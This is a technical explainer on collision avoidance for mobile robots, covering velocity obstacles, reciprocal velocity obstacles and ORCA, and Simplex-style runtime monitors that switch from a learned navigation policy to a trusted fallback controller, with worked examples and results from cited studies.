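Fiorini and Shiller, in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, reduce collision avoidance to plane geometry. They treat the robot and the object as discs, then shrink the robot to a point and enlarge the object's disc by the robot's radius, so that its new radius R is the sum of the two original radii. The two collide when the point enters the enlarged disc. Subtracting the object's velocity from the robot's gives the relative velocity, which is the robot's motion as seen from the object. If both velocities stay constant, the robot will hit the object if and only if a ray from the robot in the direction of the relative velocity crosses the enlarged disc.

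The rays that cross the disc fill a wedge between its two tangents, which Fiorini and Shiller call the collision cone. If the centres are a distance d apart, the angle θ between the middle of the cone and either edge satisfies

$$\sin\theta = \frac{R}{d}.$$

The cone contains relative velocities, but the planner has to choose the robot's own velocity. Adding the object's velocity to every velocity in the cone gives the velocity obstacle,

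$$VO = \{\, v_A : \lVert (p_A + v_A t) - (p_B + v_B t) \rVert \le R \ \text{ for some } t > 0 \,\},$$

where p_A and v_A are the robot's position and velocity, and p_B and v_B are the object's.

Suppose the delivery robot is crossing an open hall and a second robot is coming straight towards it. The delivery robot is at the origin with velocity (1, 0) m/s, the other is at (5, 0) m with velocity (−1, 0) m/s, and their combined radius is 1 m. The relative velocity is (2, 0) m/s, which points down the middle of a cone with a half-angle of 11.5 degrees. The gap between the two discs is 4 m and closes at 2 m/s, so they will collide in 2 seconds.

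If the delivery robot keeps its forward speed, it needs a sideways speed of 2 tan θ, or about 0.41 m/s, to leave the cone. The smallest change in velocity that gets it out is slightly less, 2 sin θ = 0.4 m/s, at right angles to the edge of the cone. This change also slows the robot a little, giving a new velocity of (0.92, 0.39) m/s.

Stopping only delays the collision from 2 seconds to 4, because the delivery robot's velocity relative to the other robot is then (1, 0) m/s, which is still inside the cone.

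With several objects, a velocity is safe only if it lies outside all of their velocity obstacles. A stationary object also has a velocity obstacle, with its tip at zero velocity. Real objects turn and change speed, so the planner recomputes their velocity obstacles at regular intervals.

### Velocities within reach

The robot must also be able to reach the chosen velocity within one planning step. Fiorini and Shiller find the set of reachable velocities by multiplying each feasible acceleration by the length of the step and adding the result to the current velocity. They then remove the velocities that fall inside a velocity obstacle. The remaining set, called the reachable avoidance velocities, is sometimes empty.

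If the planner considers only velocities the delivery robot can reach within one control cycle, it finds no safe velocity in the hall. The robot accelerates at up to 1 m/s², so it can change its velocity by only 0.1 m/s in a cycle of a tenth of a second, and the nearest safe velocity is 0.4 m/s away. With a planning step of half a second, the robot can change its velocity by up to 0.5 m/s, which is enough to reach it.

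When an object crosses the robot's path, the remaining velocities fall into up to three groups: those that take the robot in front of the object, behind it, or away from it altogether. An engineer can therefore tell the planner which kind of manoeuvre to prefer. Fiorini and Shiller suggest that a car might pass behind a big truck even if it could pass in front, in case the truck's speed was measured wrongly. Passing behind also seems a sensible default for a fallback planner, which takes over when something has already gone wrong.

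Fiorini and Shiller compared several selection rules in a simulated highway scene where a vehicle in the left lane had to reach an exit on the right without hitting two other vehicles. A search over whole sequences of manoeuvres took the vehicle to the exit in 3.5 seconds. Always choosing the fastest safe velocity that pointed roughly towards the exit took 3.56 seconds, and always heading straight for the exit took 6.07 seconds. When one of the other vehicles drove faster, the fastest-velocity rule made the vehicle miss its exit, but it still avoided a collision.

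### Why two robots using the plain method oscillate

The plain method assumes the other robot will not react. If the other robot uses the same method, both react at once. In the hall, the delivery robot changes its velocity to (0.92, 0.39) and the other robot changes its velocity to (−0.92, −0.39). The relative velocity is then (1.84, 0.78), about twice as far from the middle of the cone as necessary.

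In the next cycle, each planner finds that its robot can return to its preferred velocity, because the other robot's swerve alone would prevent a collision. Both robots then drive straight ahead again, which puts them back on a collision course, so both swerve again in the following cycle. van den Berg, Lin and Manocha show in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* that this happens even when both robots have chosen to pass on the same side.

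Their remedy is to choose the average of the robot's current velocity and a velocity outside the velocity obstacle. This moves the tip of the cone from the other robot's velocity to the midpoint between the two robots' current velocities. They call the shifted cone the reciprocal velocity obstacle. In the example, its tip is at (0, 0), and the delivery robot must change its velocity by at least 0.2 m/s to leave it, half as much as before. The delivery robot changes to (0.96, 0.20) and the other to (−0.96, −0.20). Their relative velocity is then (1.92, 0.39), which lies on the edge of the collision cone, so the two discs just miss each other.

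The delivery robot's new velocity is also the average of the two velocities it was oscillating between. Each robot now makes half the correction in every cycle instead of all of it in every other cycle.

The proof that this is safe uses a simple identity. With v′ for the new velocities,

$$v'_A - v'_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2v'_A - v_A - v_B) + (v_A + v_B - 2v'_B)\big].$$

If both robots choose velocities outside each other's reciprocal velocity obstacle, both terms in round brackets lie outside the collision cone. If both terms also lie on the same side of the cone, so does their average, because the points beyond one edge of the cone form a half-plane, and the midpoint of two points in a half-plane is also in it. The new relative velocity is therefore safe. If the terms lie on opposite sides, their average can fall inside the cone. The robots then behave like two people who meet in a corridor,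 both step to the same side, and then both step back. Van den Berg and colleagues call this a reciprocal dance and distinguish it from the oscillation of the plain method.

Two robots can agree on a side without communicating if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. If the smallest change for one robot is u, the smallest change for the other is −u, and both changes lead to the same side. These opposite changes leave the midpoint of the two velocities unchanged, so the tip of the shifted cone stays where it was. The old velocities therefore remain forbidden, and the robots stop oscillating.

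In an exact head-on approach, like the one in the hall, left and right are equally close, so the rule does not determine which side to take, and the engineer has to add a convention such as "pass on the left".

In simulation, van den Berg and colleagues placed 12 robots on a circle and sent each one to the opposite point. Plain velocity obstacles produced chaotic, oscillating paths, while the reciprocal version produced smooth ones without collisions. The robots had no acceleration limit.

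### ORCA: one straight line per neighbour

Several cones can split the permitted velocities into many separate regions, which makes the best one harder to find. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) replaces each cone with a single straight line. *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and builds a planner on it.

For each neighbour, ORCA finds the smallest change u that takes the relative velocity out of the cone. It assigns half of that change to the robot. If n is the direction at right angles to the edge of the cone, pointing outwards, the robot may use any velocity v that satisfies

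$$\big(v - (v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u)\big)\cdot n \ge 0.$$

The allowed velocities form a half-plane, which is everything on one side of a line. In the hall, the line runs through (0, 0) and (0.96, 0.20), and the delivery robot may use any velocity on the line or to its left. This means the robot's sideways speed must be at least 0.204 times its forward speed.

The planner then looks for the velocity closest to the preferred one that satisfies the conditions for all neighbours. The velocity has only two components, and each condition restricts it to one side of a straight line. This makes the problem a low-dimensional linear program, which can be solved very quickly.

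A wall adds another line. If a wall runs 0.3 metres from the delivery robot's left side and the planner looks 3 seconds ahead, the robot may move left at no more than 0.1 m/s. The closest velocity to (1, 0) that satisfies both conditions is (0.49, 0.10). The robot drives at about half speed and still gets past, as long as the other robot makes its half of the change.

The simplification also rules out some safe manoeuvres. The delivery robot could have passed on the right at nearly full speed if the other robot had done the same, but the half-plane excludes that option. ORCA may therefore slow a robot down, or find no permitted velocity at all, even when there is a free passage on the other side.

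### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee against collisions holds only if the objects keep their velocities, the planner knows their sizes, neighbours take their share of the avoiding action, and the robot can change its velocity instantly.

The delivery robot's choice in the hall leaves no margin for error. Suppose it takes the whole correction and drives at (1, 0.41), expecting to barely miss the other robot. If the other robot drifts towards the same side at 0.1 m/s, the smallest distance between the centres falls from 1 metre to 0.76, and the two collide. Recomputing every cycle corrects many such errors. A designer can also treat the objects as larger than they are. A combined radius of 1.23 metres instead of 1 would allow for a drift of 0.1 m/s from the beginning, but the robot would also give up narrow gaps that it could have used.

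Shiller and others extended the method to nonlinear velocity obstacles for objects that follow a known curve, such as a car on a roundabout. Stern and Shiller (2025), in *Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments using Acceleration Obstacles*, note that these need far fewer corrections than linear ones. But the planner has to be given the curve, and a person who changes their mind doesn't follow a known path.

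The disc that represents an obstacle can be too large or too small. A trolley 1.6 metres long and 0.6 metres wide needs a disc with a radius of 0.85 metres to cover it, which rules out many velocities that would take the robot safely past the trolley's side. If the laser sees only the front of the trolley, the software may give it a radius of 0.3 metres, and the guarantee then covers only part of the trolley.

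Good velocity measurements are just as important. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested their planner with three real robots and up to three pedestrians at a time in a 6 by 6 metre arena, where twelve cameras tracked markers on everyone. A delivery robot would have to estimate velocities from its own laser while moving.

ORCA assumes that both objects will help avoid a collision, which is its most doubtful assumption for a fallback planner. If the delivery robot makes half the required velocity change and the other object is a cart that makes none, the relative velocity is (1.96, 0.20). This is only 5.7 degrees from the middle of the cone, and it must be 11.5 degrees away to leave the cone. The planner can correct again in the next cycle, but ORCA again assigns half of the remaining change to the cart.

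In *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested several planners in simulation among obstacles that avoided each other but did not react to the robot. Each planner ran the same 100 scenarios at each obstacle density, in a 25 by 25 metre space and with limited acceleration. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Moving obstacles | ORCA | Dynamic window approach | AVOCADO | Gao and colleagues' method |
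|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 86% | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| 30 | 67% | 82% | 89% | 96% |

At the highest density, ORCA did clearly worse than the dynamic window approach, although only ORCA accounts for the obstacles' velocities. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The test also breaks ORCA's assumptions that neighbours cooperate and that velocities can change instantly. The figures for AVOCADO suggest that the lack of cooperation is a large part of the problem. AVOCADO uses the same half-planes as ORCA but estimates how much each neighbour is cooperating, by comparing the neighbour's change of velocity with the change needed to avoid a collision. If the neighbour does nothing, the robot gradually takes over the whole manoeuvre.

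Assuming from the outset that other agents will not cooperate can cause collisions. In a head-on encounter simulated by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a robot running AVOCADO with a strong initial assumption of this kind avoided an agent that ignored it, but collided with another robot running AVOCADO because its estimate of cooperation did not adapt quickly enough. A neutral starting point worked in both cases.

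The last assumption is that the robot changes its velocity instantly. The delivery robot in the hall needs about 0.4 seconds to reach a sideways speed of 0.41 m/s, so it moves less far sideways in that time than the calculation assumes. The smallest distance between the centres is then 0.92 metres instead of 1, and the robots touch, although the chosen velocity would be safe if the robot reached it instantly. Aiming for 0.45 m/s would be enough to avoid the collision. The delivery robot also has two driven wheels and cannot slide sideways, so it needs extra time to turn first.

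Acceleration obstacles remove the assumption that a robot can change velocity instantly. An acceleration obstacle is the set of constant accelerations that lead to a collision, given the present positions and velocities. Stern and Shiller derived a formula for its boundary. Gao and colleagues argue that some accelerations on this boundary make the robot graze the obstacle at one moment but collide with it at another. They therefore check the whole trajectory, then limit the allowed accelerations with one straight line per obstacle, as ORCA does with velocities. Their planner still needs each obstacle's future acceleration, which it treats as constant within each control cycle.

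### How far ahead to look

A velocity obstacle includes velocities that would lead to a collision at any time in the future, so a cart at the far end of a long hall can rule out a velocity because of a predicted collision a minute away, even if the cart and the robot will both have turned off long before then. Fiorini and Shiller recognise that this makes the method too cautious, and suggest considering only objects that the robot would hit within a set time, called the time horizon.

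A horizon τ cuts the tip off the cone. On a head-on course, the robot may approach an object as long as the gap divided by the closing speed is more than τ. With a horizon of 3 seconds and a gap of 4 metres, the closing speed may be up to 1.33 m/s. If the oncoming robot is moving at 1 m/s, the delivery robot could drive towards it at 0.33 m/s or stand still, both of which the full cone forbids. The permitted speed falls as the gap shrinks, and when less than 3 metres are left, the delivery robot has to back away or move aside.

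If the horizon is too short, the planner reacts too late to avoid a collision. The minimum horizon depends on how fast the robot can accelerate. In the hall, if neither robot reacts, their centres meet after d/2 seconds, where d is the distance between them in metres. By then the delivery robot must be at least 1 metre from where it would otherwise have been. At 1 m/s², that takes 1.41 seconds, whatever direction it accelerates in. Once the centres are less than 2.83 metres apart, and the robots less than 0.91 seconds from contact, no manoeuvre can prevent the collision.

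At exactly this distance, the delivery robot can still avoid a collision with one manoeuvre, accelerating diagonally, half braking and half moving sideways. If it first needs 0.1 seconds to react, the limit rises to about one second before contact. A horizon of half a second would allow velocities that make a collision unavoidable. For a wall, the robot needs a horizon of only 0.6 seconds, because the wall does not move and the robot can stop within 0.6 metres.

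Gal, Shiller and Rimon proposed choosing the time horizon so that the velocity obstacle excludes velocities that lead to an unavoidable collision. Engineers can then calculate the horizon instead of tuning it by trial and error. The calculation still assumes that the object's velocity is constant, and it considers one object at a time, so it can miss cases where each of two objects blocks the escape route left by the other.

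### When no velocity is permitted

In a crowd, the forbidden sets can cover every velocity the robot can reach. The same can happen with only one other object in the delivery robot's corridor. The robot and the object have a combined radius of 1 metre, so side by side they fill the corridor's 2-metre width. If the object comes down the middle and does not give way, the robot can avoid it only by backing away at the same speed.

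When no velocity satisfies every constraint, the planner still has to issue a command. According to Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, ORCA then picks the "least unsafe" velocity, the one that violates the half-plane constraints by the smallest distance. The method of Gao and colleagues similarly adds a penalty for each violated condition. Both rules always produce a command, but neither guarantees that it is safe.

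Van den Berg and colleagues score every reachable velocity v instead, and choose the one with the lowest penalty,

$$\text{penalty}(v) = \frac{w}{t_c(v)} + \lVert v_{\text{pref}} - v \rVert,$$

where t_c is the time to collision and v_pref the preferred velocity. The weight w sets how much the planner cares about collisions compared with progress. The paper describes it as a way to make simulated characters more aggressive or more sluggish.

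On a real robot in the corridor, the weight has a very concrete meaning. Let the gap be g metres, the oncoming object's speed 1 m/s and the robot's forward speed x. The time to collision is g/(1 + x), so the penalty is

$$\frac{w\,(1+x)}{g} + (1 - x).$$

If w is smaller than the gap g, the penalty falls as the speed x rises, so driving at full speed towards the object scores best. The robot begins to brake only when the gap is smaller than w. With w set to 1 metre, it brakes with 1 metre left, but it needs 1.7 metres to be at rest by the time the object arrives. A value of w that looks reasonable in a crowd simulation could make a fallback planner steer the robot into a cart.

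### Standing still without a collision

A robot can also satisfy every safety condition and still never reach its goal. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, define deadlock as an equilibrium in which the robots stop before they reach their goals. Their paper analyzes controllers based on control barrier functions, but robots using velocity obstacles can deadlock too.

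Suppose the delivery robot and the robot facing it are in a passage only wide enough for one. The other robot's half-plane lets the delivery robot move forward only if it also moves left, and the wall blocks it from moving left. The permitted velocity closest to its preferred one is therefore zero. The other robot has the same constraints, so both stop. With a short time horizon, they creep closer before stopping, but neither gets through. One would have to back out, away from its goal, and nothing in the method makes it do so.

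Van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their robots can also get stuck in dead ends, such as a U-shaped obstacle. They recommend using a map of routes to determine the preferred velocity, which A* already does in the delivery robot. A* does not help in the narrow passage unless the software adds the other robot to its map.

Perfect symmetry can also cause deadlock in open space. In tests by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, ORCA failed in every scenario in which only cooperating robots crossed a circle. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with 4, 8 and 12 robots, and ORCA completed all three, taking 12.4 seconds with four robots and 22.1 seconds with 12. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues used a much larger circle, with a radius of 10 metres, or because the two programs differed, since even a small rounding error can break a symmetry. Deadlock therefore seems to depend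 heavily on details that designers rarely control.

The usual fix is to add a little random noise to the measured velocities. AVOCADO adds noise while a neighbour is far away and removes it as a collision gets closer. Noise is a drawback in a fallback planner because it makes the planner nondeterministic, so faults are harder to reproduce. A fixed rule for ties avoids this problem. For example, the controller of Gao and colleagues always passes on the left when the approach is exactly head-on.

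### At the moment of takeover

When a monitor hands control to a planner based on velocity obstacles, the learned policy has already determined the robot's position and velocity. That velocity may already be inside a velocity obstacle, and the planner must then move it out with the time and acceleration available. The analysis below is based on the geometry of the method and the braking formulas, not on the performance of deployed fallbacks.

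For the two robots approaching each other at 1 m/s each, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the outcome depends on the gap between them when the fallback takes over. The table assumes an open floor and an oncoming robot that does not react.

| Gap at takeover | Time to contact | What the fallback planner can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.03 m | More than 1.01 s | Avoid contact by braking and moving aside |
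| 1.70 to 2.03 m | 0.85 to 1.01 s | Bring the robot to rest before contact |
| Less than 1.70 m | Less than 0.85 s | Reduce the speed of the impact |

The first row applies to a robot that can accelerate in any direction. A two-wheeled robot that keeps driving at 1 m/s and turns at its maximum rate of 1 radian per second needs a gap of about 2.15 metres. A wall on one side or a second moving object increases the gap it needs. A state is recoverable, meaning the robot can avoid contact altogether, only if the gap is above the limit for that robot and its surroundings.

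Even if the gap is large enough, the robot is guaranteed not to collide within the time horizon only if a safe velocity exists, the robot reaches it in time with some margin, and the objects keep the velocities the planner measured. When an object changes course, the planner recalculates from the new situation, which may be worse. Mitsch and colleagues observe that other moving agents can cause a collision even if the robot does everything it can to prevent one. They therefore prove passive safety for moving obstacles, because it needs only minimal assumptions about how the obstacles behave.

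A planner like ORCA, which splits the change needed to avoid a collision between two robots, also requires the other robot to make its half, and a takeover can easily break this condition. Suppose two delivery robots meet, each steered by its own learned policy, and the monitor in one of them switches to ORCA. The other robot is still controlled by its network, which may not make its half of the change. Gao and colleagues encountered a similar mismatch when they tested SICNav, a planner that predicts its neighbours' movements by assuming that they use ORCA. When every robot ran SICNav instead, the test failed with 4, 8 and 12 robots, and the team suspects that the wrong prediction contributed.

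A fallback planner should therefore rely on a neighbour to do part of the manoeuvre only when it has confirmation that the neighbour is currently running the same avoidance program, for example from a broadcast of each robot's active controller. Otherwise, it should plan to do the whole manoeuvre itself. In the hall, this means planning for a velocity change of 0.4 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, which takes twice as long at the same acceleration.

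The planner also needs a separate braking rule for the cases in the two lower rows of the table, where every velocity the robot can reach in time leads to contact. In these cases, a rule that weighs collisions against progress may keep the robot driving.

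## How the monitor decides when to hand over control

The monitor has to hand over control while the robot is still in a recoverable state, because a fallback planner that takes over too late can only make a collision less severe. But if the monitor hands over too readily, the learned network rarely controls the robot. The basic rule comes from the Simplex architecture, and later designs differ mainly in how they test whether a state is recoverable.

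### The Simplex architecture

One traditional way to make critical software robust is to have several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned whether this diversity helps and proposed relying on one simple component instead.

A sorting program illustrates the idea. Bubble sort is slow, but it is short enough for a programmer to prove it correct. A faster program may contain bugs. The system runs the fast program, checks that the result is in order and contains the same items as the input, and falls back on bubble sort if either check fails. The user always gets a correct list, usually quickly.

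Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes Simplex as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. It suits systems that have minimum requirements a simple algorithm can meet and additional ones that need a complicated algorithm. For the delivery robot, the minimum might be to avoid collisions, and the additional requirement might be to move smoothly through a crowd.

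Unlike the sorting system, a robot can't check the result of its driving before using it. Once it has hit a wall, the fallback can't help. Sha therefore uses forward recovery, in which the trusted controller takes the system from its current state back to a good one. This only works from some states, so the monitor has to look ahead. According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. They later used it with neural networks.

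### The rule and its proof

Let R be the set of recoverable states, x_k the robot's state at the monitor's k-th decision, and T the time until the next decision. Reach_T(x_k) is the set of all states the robot could pass through in that time, for any command the network might give and any disturbance the model allows. The network keeps control only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_T(x_k) \subseteq R.$$

If even one of these states is not recoverable, the fallback takes over immediately.

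Induction from a recoverable starting state proves that this is safe. If x_k is recoverable and the test passes, every state up to and including x_{k+1} is also recoverable. If the test fails, the fallback steers from x_k, and x_{k+1} is recoverable because the fallback can continue the maneuver it started at x_k.

The proof needs several assumptions besides a recoverable starting state. The monitor must know the robot's current state, and its prediction must cover everything that can happen before the next decision. The set R in the software must not contain any state from which the fallback would fail. The monitor and the fallback must run on time, even if the computer running the network hangs. Whatever the fallback assumes about people's movements must remain true until the fallback finishes.

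*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar conditions for a self-driving car. The car starts in a set of safe states, the fallback safety layer always has an action that keeps it in that set, and the check never approves an action that violates the safety constraints. The paper proves that, under these conditions, every action the system selects satisfies the constraints. This result extends from one step to a whole journey only if the constraints also require each action to keep the car in the safe set, and the paper states that requirement explicitly only for the fallback's own action.

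The rule does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. For that, the wrapper needs a further condition on progress. The rule also does not specify what the fallback does. Where standing still is dangerous, the robot needs several fallback manoeuvres to choose from.

### The stopping test

Suppose a faster delivery robot is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a closed door. It brakes at 1 m/s², needs 0.2 seconds to react, and has a monitor that decides every 0.1 seconds. If the fallback simply brakes, a state is recoverable when the free distance ahead is at least

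$$1.5 \cdot 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \cdot 1} = 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 \text{ m}.$$

The monitor must switch to the fallback planner when less than 1.575 metres are free. The robot travels another 0.15 metres before the next decision, and it must still have at least 1.425 metres free at that point.

If the scanner measures 1.70, 1.55 and 1.40 metres at three successive decisions, a monitor with a threshold of 1.575 metres hands over control at the second, and the robot stops 12.5 centimetres from the door. With a threshold of 1.425 metres, the monitor hands over at the third, and the robot hits the door at about 0.2 m/s.

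The calculation assumes that the network keeps the robot's speed constant. If the network could accelerate the robot at 1 m/s² until the next decision, the robot would need 1.755 metres. A monitor can use the speed the network has requested if it receives each command before the motors do; otherwise it has to allow for the worst command. Any error in the measured distance adds to the distance required.

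### A balancing pole and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems with very different recoverable sets. The first balances a pole on the end of a motor-driven arm. A network with 769 adjustable numbers does the balancing, and a simple classical controller is ready to take over. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. The team approximated the set of states from which the classical controller can recover by an ellipsoid,

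$$x^{\top} P x < 1,$$

where the matrix P determines its shape. The left side serves as an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and triggers the switch at 1. To check the ellipsoid, the team simulated the classical controller from many points on its boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it recovered every time. In an experiment with the real pole, a push drove the network towards losing its balance. The monitor switched, and the classical controller brought the pole back.

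This monitor tests the current state instead of the next one, the same shortcut as using a threshold of 1.425 metres in the corridor. The team left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments. The part of the recoverable set outside the ellipsoid acts as a margin, but the team did not prove that this margin is always big enough.

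The monitor also hands over control if the network's output is late. This could realistically happen, since the slowest output measured took 3.98 milliseconds and the controller needs one every 4 milliseconds.

For the corridor rover, the team used three zones around the vehicle instead of a formula. They limited its speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and made it stop in the inner zone. They set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. In one test, the rover drove at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones prevented a collision. In another, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the command to stop came within 0.1 seconds.

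The team made the side zones smaller than the front one because larger zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered the smaller zones sufficient because the network normally commands at most 1 m/s. When they doubled that limit to imitate a cyberattack, the monitor cut the speed several times, and the rover reached the end without a full stop.

### What can trigger the switch

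The stopping test uses distance and speed, but a monitor can also watch other signals. The table compares five types of trigger.

| Trigger | What it measures | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision | Time or distance to contact if the present motion continues | An obstacle the network was about to steer around | An obstacle that the sensors miss or that changes course |
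| Reachable set | All states the robot could get into before a set time | A collision that is possible only because the calculation rounds up | Motion outside the model, such as wheel slip |
| The policy's own uncertainty | How widely the policy's plausible answers differ | Two equally good ways around a pillar | A confident mistake |
| Unfamiliar input | How far the input is from the training data | New posters on the wall | A mistake in a familiar corridor |
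| Learned risk score | How often similar situations ended in a collision | A harmless situation that resembles past collisions | A danger that was rare in the training runs |

Stopping distance is a better basis for handing over control than a fixed warning time, even though a predicted collision is easy to compute. A monitor that switches to the fallback planner one second before contact leaves 1.5 metres to stop when the robot drives at 1.5 m/s, which can be too late. At 0.5 m/s, it switches with 0.5 metres left, although 0.275 metres would be enough.

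Reachable sets come closest to the formal rule. A program typically encloses all possible current states in a simple shape, such as a box, and moves the box forward in small steps. The true set bends as the robot turns, so each new box also contains states the robot cannot reach. This excess accumulates, which is called the wrapping effect, and makes the monitor switch too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that tight calculations for nonlinear systems are usually too slow to run while the robot is driving.

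Engineers can measure a policy's uncertainty by training several networks on the same task and comparing their answers. This check misses any mistake that all the networks have learned, because their answers still match. Tiny malicious changes to an image can also make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Nesti and colleagues list uncertainty and unfamiliar input as possible triggers but did not test either. Tests of the InFeR detector give some idea of the errors to expect with unfamiliar input, including missed obstacles at close range.

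The uncertainty and unfamiliarity triggers describe the network, not the fallback, so they can cause an earlier handover but can't replace the test for recoverability.

A monitor can switch to the fallback planner whenever any one of several triggers fires. If two triggers each miss 10% of dangers and their misses are independent, only 1% of dangers are missed by both. However, their false alarms add up, and the misses are unlikely to be independent if both triggers use the same laser scan.

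### A learned risk score with a learned recovery

Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, tested a learned risk score on a small wheeled robot. They first trained a navigation policy by reinforcement learning and froze it. The policy's input is a grid of the robot's surroundings that also shows where people are likely to move and how uncertain those predictions are. The team then ran the policy 50,000 times in simulation and trained a second network on the results to predict whether the policy would cause a collision within the next four seconds. Some other designs train the switch itself.

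The monitor hands control to the fallback planner when the risk score reaches 0.634 and hands it back when the score falls to 0.317. The team chose the upper threshold using runs held out of training, where it caught 90.0% of the dangerous cases and raised a false alarm in 1.14% of the safe ones. If that false-alarm rate applies to each of the robot's ten decisions per second, the monitor would average one false alarm about every nine seconds of safe driving, although false alarms probably come in clusters. The score is not a calibrated probability, so 0.634 does not mean a 63.4% risk of collision.

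When the monitor switches, a third network takes over. Feng and colleagues also trained this recovery policy by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding it for lowering the risk score. The system is therefore structured like a Simplex architecture but has no trusted controller, and the team offers no formal guarantee. The table compares its performance with that of the dynamic window approach in 90 simulated tasks in a hospital-like building and 24 runs with a real robot.

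| Test and controller | Reached goal | Collision | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, policy alone | 68.9% | 25.6% | 5.6% |
| Simulation, policy with recovery | 76.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Simulation, dynamic window approach | 51.1% | 15.6% | 33.3% |
| Robot, policy alone | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Robot, policy with recovery | 83.3% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot, dynamic window approach | 62.5% | 8.3% | 29.2% |

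In simulation, where any approach to within about ten centimetres counted as a collision, recovery cut collisions from 23 to 12. Successes rose by seven and timeouts by four. On the real robot, collisions fell from five to one, but with so few runs this could be chance.

These results don't show whether a learned recovery policy is better than a classical fallback, because the team never tested a classical planner as the fallback. On its own, the dynamic window approach collided about as often in simulation as the whole learned system, but it ran out of time far more often. ORCA collided in 65.6% of the tasks, which suggests it would be a poor fallback in crowds. But the team did not tune the classical planners for this test.

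The thresholds would not suit every robot. Feng and colleagues required an average warning of at least half a second before a collision, but their robot drives at no more than 0.22 m/s. The delivery robot needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s.

The same score triggers the handover, rewards the recovery policy and determines when to hand control back. If it underestimates the danger in some situation, the recovery policy may have learned to seek out that situation, and the monitor will then return control to the navigation network there. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that recovery can take the robot into states that the risk network did not encounter in training.

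### Handing control back

If the monitor uses the same threshold to hand control to the fallback and to return it to the network, control can switch rapidly back and forth. When the delivery robot brakes in front of the door, its stopping distance shrinks faster than the free distance. At 0.4 m/s, with 20.5 centimetres left, the test requires only 20 centimetres, so the monitor returns control to the network. If the network holds that speed, the robot has 16.5 centimetres left at the next decision, and the fallback brakes again. Each step is safe, but the robot jerks towards the door, its motors wear, and it gets no closer to its goal.

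Hysteresis prevents repeated switching by setting a stricter condition for handing back control than for taking over. If the network regained control only when the robot had half a metre more clearance than the test requires, the fallback would stay in control until a planner had steered the robot away from the door. For the balancing pole, Nesti and colleagues switch to the classical controller when the instability index reaches 1 and return control when it falls below 0.1. Feng and colleagues set their return threshold to half the takeover threshold. After a full stop, the rover needs a person to confirm that it may continue.

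Another remedy is a minimum holding time, which keeps the fallback in control for, say, two seconds after each switch to it. Control theorists also use holding times because two controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable if they alternate too quickly. The holding time must not apply to the network, because the monitor could not step in if the test failed during those two seconds, and the safety proof would no longer hold.

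A fixed holding time also makes every false alarm last longer. In one run by Jäger and colleagues, a jump in the replanned path triggered the fallback for a single control period of 0.05 seconds. With a two-second holding time, the fallback would have run forty times as long.

Jäger and colleagues therefore use the robot's state instead of a timer to decide when to return control. The network regains control once the robot is inside a small region around the path where they have proved the fallback stable. In simulation, they found no systematic difference between hand-back thresholds of 80%, 90% and 100% of that region's limit. In their system, the region lies well inside the boundary at which the monitor takes control away, so the two conditions already have a gap between them. Hysteresis matters more when the two boundaries are close together.

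### Choosing among several trusted controllers

A monitor can leave the network in control for longer if it has several fallbacks, because only one of them has to be able to recover from a given state. Jäger and colleagues tested this on an outdoor delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of a planned path. Both of their fallbacks steer along an arc towards a point further along the path. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster.

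The team calculated the recoverable sets in advance. They divided the combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells. For each cell, a program computed a reachable set covering 3.5 seconds and accepted the cell if the robot always stayed within one metre of the path and entered the stable region. Otherwise it split the cell and tested the smaller cells, up to a limit. It repeated this for different ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.

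During the drive, the monitor only has to look up the right cells. It estimates the curvature of the path ahead, predicts the state that the network's next command would lead to, and checks whether either trusted controller could recover from it. If so, the network's command goes through, and the monitor records which controller passed. If neither passes, the recorded controller takes over. It can recover the robot if the earlier prediction was right, because the robot is now in the state that the monitor checked one step earlier. During a recovery, the monitor may switch to a faster controller but never back to a slower one, which limits the number of switches. On the robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

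In a simulation with the same dynamics as the calculation, the method worked as the theory predicts. The team reversed the driving controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. With both fallbacks available, the monitor switched at an average error of 0.439 metres, a small gain over 0.406 metres with only the slower fallback and 0.392 metres with only the faster one.

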